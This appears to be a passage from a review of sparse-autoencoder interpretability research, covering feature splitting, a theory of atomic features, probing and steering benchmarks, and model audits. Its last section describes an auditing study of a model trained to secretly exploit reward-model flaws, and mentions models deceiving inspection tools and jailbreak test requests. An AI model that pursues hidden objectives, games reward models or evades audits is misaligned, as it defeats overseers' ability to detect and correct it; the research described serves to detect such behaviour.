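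Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, show this happening in SAEs trained on Google's gemini-embedding-2, an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. The table shows how often the best feature for "begins with a" was active in SAEs of three sizes, as a percentage of the inputs with each two-letter beginning.

| Features in the SAE | ah | ab | ap | as |
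|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

In the middle SAE, other features activated instead of the first feature on most inputs beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". Their directions were mixtures, such as 0.85 of "ab" and 0.36 of "a". Someone who studied only this SAE might have named the first feature "begins with ah", which would have described its activations reasonably well but given a misleading picture of what the model represents.

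The general feature reappeared in the largest SAE. The dip also disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features per text as the largest ones. This suggests that much of the splitting happens because SAEs are too small or too sparse, not because the model lacks a general feature.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues use results like this to defend the idea that a model has a definite set of features. Their theory starts from the assumption that every vector the model produces is a sum of a few "atoms" from a very large fixed set, and that the atoms' directions are distinct enough to identify from the vector which atoms went into it.

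They proved that if this is true and the atoms occur in enough different combinations, no other set of the same size can describe every vector exactly with as few atoms at a time. Under the same conditions, a smaller set can describe every vector exactly only if it sometimes needs at least twice as many atoms for a single vector.

Real SAEs are too small to hold all the atoms, and they only approximate the vectors. A second theorem says that such an SAE will still find an atom if

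share of texts with the atom ≥ C × total of the shares for all atoms beyond the *m* most common

where *m* is the number of features in the SAE and C is a constant. Common atoms therefore come first, and larger SAEs add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If the atoms' shares fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the number it covers grows only with the square root of *m*, so an SAE four times as large is sure of only twice as many.

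The experimental results were much better than the guarantee. Using the same similarity threshold as Paulo and Belrose, the team found that about 70 per cent of the features in 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data varies most, the figure was at most 15 per cent and usually close to zero.

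These numbers are consistent with the 30 per cent that Paulo and Belrose reported. Seventy per cent of 4,096 features is about 2,900, and 30 per cent of 131,000 is about 39,000. A large SAE can contain a stable core of common features and many more rare ones that vary from run to run. The theory predicts this pattern, but Peng and colleagues tested it only on two embedding models, whereas Paulo and Belrose studied layers inside language models that generate text. Nobody can check the atoms directly, so for some analyses Peng's team used the features of its largest SAE instead.

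The theory also explains why some SAE features are themselves polysemantic. One feature in a 4,096-feature SAE was active for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and a question about the robots in the *Transformers* films. The largest SAE had separate features for these. On this view, the small SAE's feature is a "molecule", a mixture of atoms that shared a direction because the SAE had too few features to represent them separately.

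If the theory is right, many features have determinate meanings, at least in the sense that a definite set of inputs activates each one. Their effects are less determinate. When one atom is active only if another is, as with "dog" and "pet", the same vectors have more than one equally good description. Take a text with pet at 2 and dog at 1, which gives (2, 1). It also equals

2.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 1)

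The second description has a different "dog" direction, but each feature is active for exactly the same texts as in the first, so an automated namer would assign the same names. If a logit has the gradient (1, 0.25), its sensitivity is 0.25 to the first dog direction and −0.25 to the second. Two researchers could therefore agree about which texts activate the feature and still disagree about whether it raises or lowers the logit.

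### Adding effects to names

For a single prompt, researchers estimate how much each active SAE-like feature contributed to later features and to the next word by multiplying activations by gradients, as in channel attribution. They draw the largest contributions as a diagram called an attribution graph, which explains one output for that prompt. Any wrong feature names carry over into the graph, and anything the features failed to reconstruct is left unnamed.

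In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used such graphs to argue that a model writing a rhyming couplet had selected the rhyming word before it wrote the second line. They also changed the features for that word to see whether the line would change.

A later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tests rhyme planning again with a different kind of direction. Given the first line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The direction for "fight" was already active at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped its strength with that of the direction for "light" and left the other activations unchanged, the line ended in "morning light". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* introduced the paper to a general audience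 in July 2026.

The change from "coming" to "morning" matters most because that word comes before the rhyme. Planning would explain it, but "light" might also have made "morning" more likely because the two words often appear together. Swapping in a rhyme with no such association, or removing "fight" without adding anything, would give more convincing evidence of planning. The paper's larger tests of such swaps concern facts rather than rhymes. On 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, swapping that step changed Sonnet 4.5's answer as intended 70 per cent of the time. For example, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 legs to 6.

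### Directions that come with a name

The method in these experiments, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, produces a direction for each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary, so the directions didn't need a naming step. The researchers took 1,000 texts and calculated how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the token's logit, both immediately and later in the text. The average of these gradients is roughly the token's direction, whereas TCAV learns a direction from examples and compares a gradient with it. The name "spider" therefore means that more activation along this direction typically makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point.

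A direction's typical effect gives it a more definite meaning than a label based on the texts that activate it most strongly, but doesn't settle what the direction does in a particular case. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The direction for "Spanish" was active in all these tasks but affected only some of the answers. Results were similar across eight passages.

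Other experiments compared J-lens directions with ordinary probes. For 90 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, the researchers made a probe for that step from a difference of means and split it into a combination of up to 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant J-lens activations fixed. Most of what the probe picked up therefore had little direct effect on the answer. These experiments show that a small part of a vector can carry most of its effect in a real model as well as in a toy example, although they didn't use SAE reconstructions.

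The J-lens can name only what a single token can express. "Prompt injection", a type of attack on language models, appears as two separate words that a reader has to connect. Some lists of top tokens make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether they are noise or represent concepts without a one-word name. The method also leaves most SAE features unnamed, because their directions aren't close to those of the J-lens. These are mostly low-level features to do with syntax and bookkeeping, and they still need names from another source.

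## Known and unknown concepts in language models

Once researchers have named a set of SAE features, they can try to use them, for example to detect a topic in a text or to make a model write about it. Two large studies tested these uses in 2025 on concepts chosen in advance, and in both, SAEs did worse than simpler methods.

### Detecting a given concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet is happy, whether an athlete plays basketball, or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They ran each text through Google's language model Gemma 2 9B, recorded the activations at the last token, and trained probes on these activations to predict the answer.

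For the SAE probes, the team took SAEs with between 16,000 and a million features, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" texts, and trained a linear classifier on those features' activations. The competing probes used the original activations, with a linear classifier or one of four other standard methods. The score was the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" text above a random "no" text. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

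Reporting the best test score from many methods favours whichever side tried more of them. The team therefore chose the best method for each task on one set of texts and scored it on another. They did this with and without SAE probes among the candidates, so the difference in scores measures what SAE probes add for someone who already has the other methods.

With up to 1,024 training texts, an SAE probe was the best candidate in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also had no average advantage with very small training sets, rare "yes" answers, wrong labels, or test texts that differed from the training texts. The team had expected them to help more under these difficult conditions, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should pick up fewer accidental patterns.

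A feature's name can mislead by describing a broader concept than the feature detects. A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. After the team translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset when they combined activations from all the tokens in a text, so Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks. It raised the share of tasks in which SAE probes beat the last-token methods from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. When the team gave the competing probes a good way of combining tokens too, the share fell to 8.7 per cent. A post about the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, calls this a recurring pattern, in which promising SAE results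 disappeared once the team found a strong baseline.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested methods for detecting concepts and steering with them, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features. A language model wrote texts that contained each concept, and the Gemma model's ordinary answers served as texts without it. Methods that needed training got 144 examples per concept. The detection test also included harder negative examples, which used a related word in a different sense.

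To steer a model, most of the methods added a multiple of a direction to its activations while it answered an instruction. Another language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so an answer that includes the concept but doesn't follow the instruction can't score well.

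The table gives averages over the four layers. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
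| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, far above the SAE features with matching descriptions. Most of that gap closed when Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose a different feature. This suggests that the SAE often had a suitable feature, but choosing by description picked out the wrong one. The team partly attributes this to the automatic descriptions, which tend to focus on single words and miss abstract ideas.

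Taking a test's concepts from SAE descriptions puts SAEs at a disadvantage when a description is wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". In a test like AxBench, this feature would be tested on detecting researchers, while the other methods could learn what "researchers" means from the examples.

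Choosing features that were better at detection did not improve steering. The linear probe was also among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Pahde and colleagues had found a similar weakness in CAVs from linear classifiers. The difference of means, which they recommended, steered better than the probe but was still much worse than prompting.

Peng and colleagues offer two explanations for the SAEs' poor results. An SAE computes its features from the original activations and usually loses some of the information, so a probe on the features is at a disadvantage to a probe on the activations. In steering, prompting is hard to beat because developers train language models to follow instructions, and "write about baseball" is an easy instruction to follow.

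### Google DeepMind's decision

Also in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give fundamental SAE research lower priority for the time being. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in a post about their attempt to find a practical use for SAEs.

They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests with jailbreaks (text added to get around a model's refusals). They then tested the probes on requests from different datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Linear probes on the original activations were almost perfect even on these new requests. Single SAE features did worse. Probes on several SAE features were almost perfect on requests like those in training, but lost more accuracy on the new ones than probes on the original activations did, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training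 the SAEs further on chat conversations helped, but probes on the original activations still did better.

The team said this result alone would not have changed its plans. It also considered other groups' negative results, known flaws in SAEs such as absorption, and how few tasks anyone had found where SAEs beat good baselines. It concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, but expected them to be useful for exploring unexplained model behaviour.

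Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to part of this reasoning in the comments on the post. He wrote that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable features, probes restricted to a few of those features might not generalise better than ordinary ones. The experiment would then show a limit of classifying with a few concepts, not a defect in SAEs. The reply was that a large gap still counts against SAEs, because it suggests that they failed to find the right concept.

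Another commenter questioned whether there was a correct concept to find. The model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the data. A linear probe can learn the labellers' concept, while an accurate SAE would find the model's and score lower as a result. The commenter suggested testing whether features predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a fairer test of how well the features describe the model, but a company that wants to block harmful requests still needs the labellers' concept.

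### Better labels for steering

More recent work suggests that AxBench underestimated SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts by topic. The forums cover subjects from cooking to physics. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens that activated the feature predicted the tag. They discarded rare tags, as well as features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

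On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though still below prompting. Skipping the check that a feature affects the output made little difference. Most features chosen only for what activates them therefore also pushed the model towards the topic in their label. The invented caption unit showed that a feature need not do this, so the result is encouraging for anyone who names features from the texts that activate them.

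The comparison with LoRA is less convincing. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher with the new labels, possibly because they were simpler, so LoRA might have too. They also kept only the best matches for popular topics, so the results are weak evidence about a typical SAE feature. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and see it mainly as a way to check labels.

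### Finding concepts in headlines and speeches

In these tests, the researcher supplied a concept and evaluated the SAE on it. Movva and colleagues (2025) instead used SAEs to suggest concepts. They had collections of texts with an outcome for each text, such as a headline's engagement or a congressional speaker's party, and wanted to know what in the texts predicted the outcome.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes their method in three steps:

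1. An SAE turns each text's embedding into a list of feature activations.
2. A statistical model picks out the features that best predict the outcome. One option is LASSO, a regression that sets most weights to zero.
3. A language model compares texts that strongly activate a chosen feature with texts that don't activate it, and describes the difference as a hypothesis.

A researcher might hypothesize that headlines about protests get more engagement. The features learned from headlines included economic inequality, direct requests and cats, and those learned from speeches included criticism of Congress for failing to act.

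Movva and colleagues compared the SAE method with selecting directly from the embeddings, asking a language model for hypotheses, using topic models, and counting short word sequences. Peng and colleagues report that the SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than these alternatives, and that raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

This is a real advantage on a useful task, but it isn't evidence about how a language model works, because the outcome was people's behaviour and the SAE supplied possible descriptions.

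### Why a discovered concept still needs a test

A hypothesis from this method is a name for a feature, and the name may be broader or narrower than the feature. Suppose that in a collection of 1,000 headlines, the 100 about violent protests average 60 clicks, the 100 about peaceful protests average 30, and the other 800 average 40. A feature is active only for the headlines about violent protests, but a language model describes it as "protests".

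Headlines that activate the feature get 60 clicks on average, about 21 more than the rest. Headlines about protests of either kind average 45, only 5 more than the others. The feature predicts clicks well, but the written hypothesis, that headlines about protests get more clicks, is a much weaker predictor.

Peng and colleagues recommend checking for this with a concept test, in which a person or a language model marks which texts contain the named concept, and those marks replace the activations. They argue that this check makes SAEs safer for discovery than for detection, because it can catch an unreliable feature before anyone relies on it. That seems right for false hypotheses, but the test can't reveal a concept that the SAE missed, since nobody will think to check it.

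SAEs may miss many of a network's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. According to the conference abstract, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder to split up than the artificial data. Still, the result means that finding many sensible features isn't evidence of having found them all.

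Checking a concept on the same texts that suggested it can also confirm a pattern that occurs in those texts only by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore applies formal tests to a large set of candidate concepts. Its SAE learned these candidates from a separate collection of texts, so the data under study didn't influence the list. Even a concept that passes may only accompany the real cause, as jerseys accompany basketball. The second step of the method from Movva and colleagues can account for other possible causes that the researcher knows about and has recorded.

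### Does the type of task explain the results?

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs work badly for acting on known concepts but well for finding unknown ones. They count a concept as unknown if the researcher can't say in advance that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For instance, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks on headlines.

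Their second example of success is a set of studies of how language models produce answers, including the rhyme-planning case. For "36 + 59", researchers found one feature for a final digit of 5 and another for adding a number near 40 to one near 50, which together led to 95. This combination would have been hard to guess and test for in advance.

An SAE produces thousands of candidates without anyone specifying what to look for, so there is good reason to expect a difference between the two kinds of task. But there is limited evidence that this explains the mixed results. Movva led the headline study and co-led the position paper, so one of the two main successes the paper cites is its own team's work. The headline study did try the obvious alternative of asking a language model for hypotheses, but language models have improved a great deal since. For the arithmetic and rhyming examples,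 Peng and colleagues describe follow-up experiments but no competing method.

The SAEs' lead mostly disappeared on other discovery tasks, where they had strong competitors. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, and found that an SAE feature for punctuation could tell them apart with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An SAE should find unexpected clues like this, but when the team ran an ordinary linear probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was also most active on punctuation, which pointed to the same problem.

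SAEs did better on a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One SAE feature for ungrammatical text was active on many sentences labelled as correct, and these often contained errors. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and disagreed with a quarter of the labels. A linear probe also found the mislabelled sentences, but the single SAE feature classified them more accurately, perhaps because the probe had learned from the wrong labels, while the SAE had learned its features without labels.

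Smith and colleagues similarly used SAEs to discover quickly that their harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They corrected this before comparing the probes. They thought they could probably have found the problem without SAEs, given more time. SAEs can therefore save effort even when other methods would find the same things.

The results for known concepts are also mixed, since better labels brought the performance of SAE steering much closer to that of fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may become useful for known concepts as well. Their distinction between known and unknown concepts is a sensible guide to where to try SAEs first, but label quality and the strength of competing methods explain at least part of SAEs' results so far.

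### Audits without a list of concerns

An audit checks a model for problems before people rely on it. If the auditors know which problems to look for, they can collect examples and train a probe, as Smith and colleagues did for harmful intent. Chris Olah, who led the work on feature visualisation, has long argued that auditors should also look for problems that nobody has named.

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Olah confirmed was accurate, Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019) describes Olah's argument for inspecting a network before release. If developers find that it has learned something dangerous, they can discard it and train another. Olah wanted inspection to happen throughout development, with methods that find problems reliably. The argument assumes that the model isn't actively trying to deceive the inspection tools.

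Olah's team measured progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labelled any image with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to work out what had changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Testing a list of concepts would be a poor way to find the change. A TCAV score for "dog" and "rifle" might show nothing, because dogs matter only when there is also a cat, and nobody would have a reason to test that combination.

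Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a similar game with a language model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it.

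The successful teams used SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. Because they had both the weights and the data, their success doesn't show that they needed to look inside the model. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was a good baseline in the game. He concluded that, compared with what he had thought, training data is easier to understand without interpretability and interpretability has an advantage on fewer tasks.

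SAEs can also help to audit training data. Peng and colleagues describe a study of the human judgements that developers use to train models. Researchers looked for features that predicted which answers people preferred, and found that people often favoured toxic answers and disfavoured ones that stressed environmental sustainability. An auditor might well have thought to test for toxicity, but probably not for sustainability.

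Marks attributes perhaps 35 per cent of interpretability's value to finding unexpected problems. He considers it more important for cases where people can name a concern but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, a model's correct answers may depend on its representation of what is true or on its representation of what the user believes. If the two always agree in the available data, no set of those examples can separate them, and a probe may learn either one.

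His example from practice is a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. Marks and colleagues removed features that a person judged to be about gender, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. The concept was known, but SAE features could still do something that an ordinary probe could not. However, deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. In the same discussion, another researcher doubted that the problem would arise often in practice, because people could instead put the effort of interpretability work into collecting better examples.
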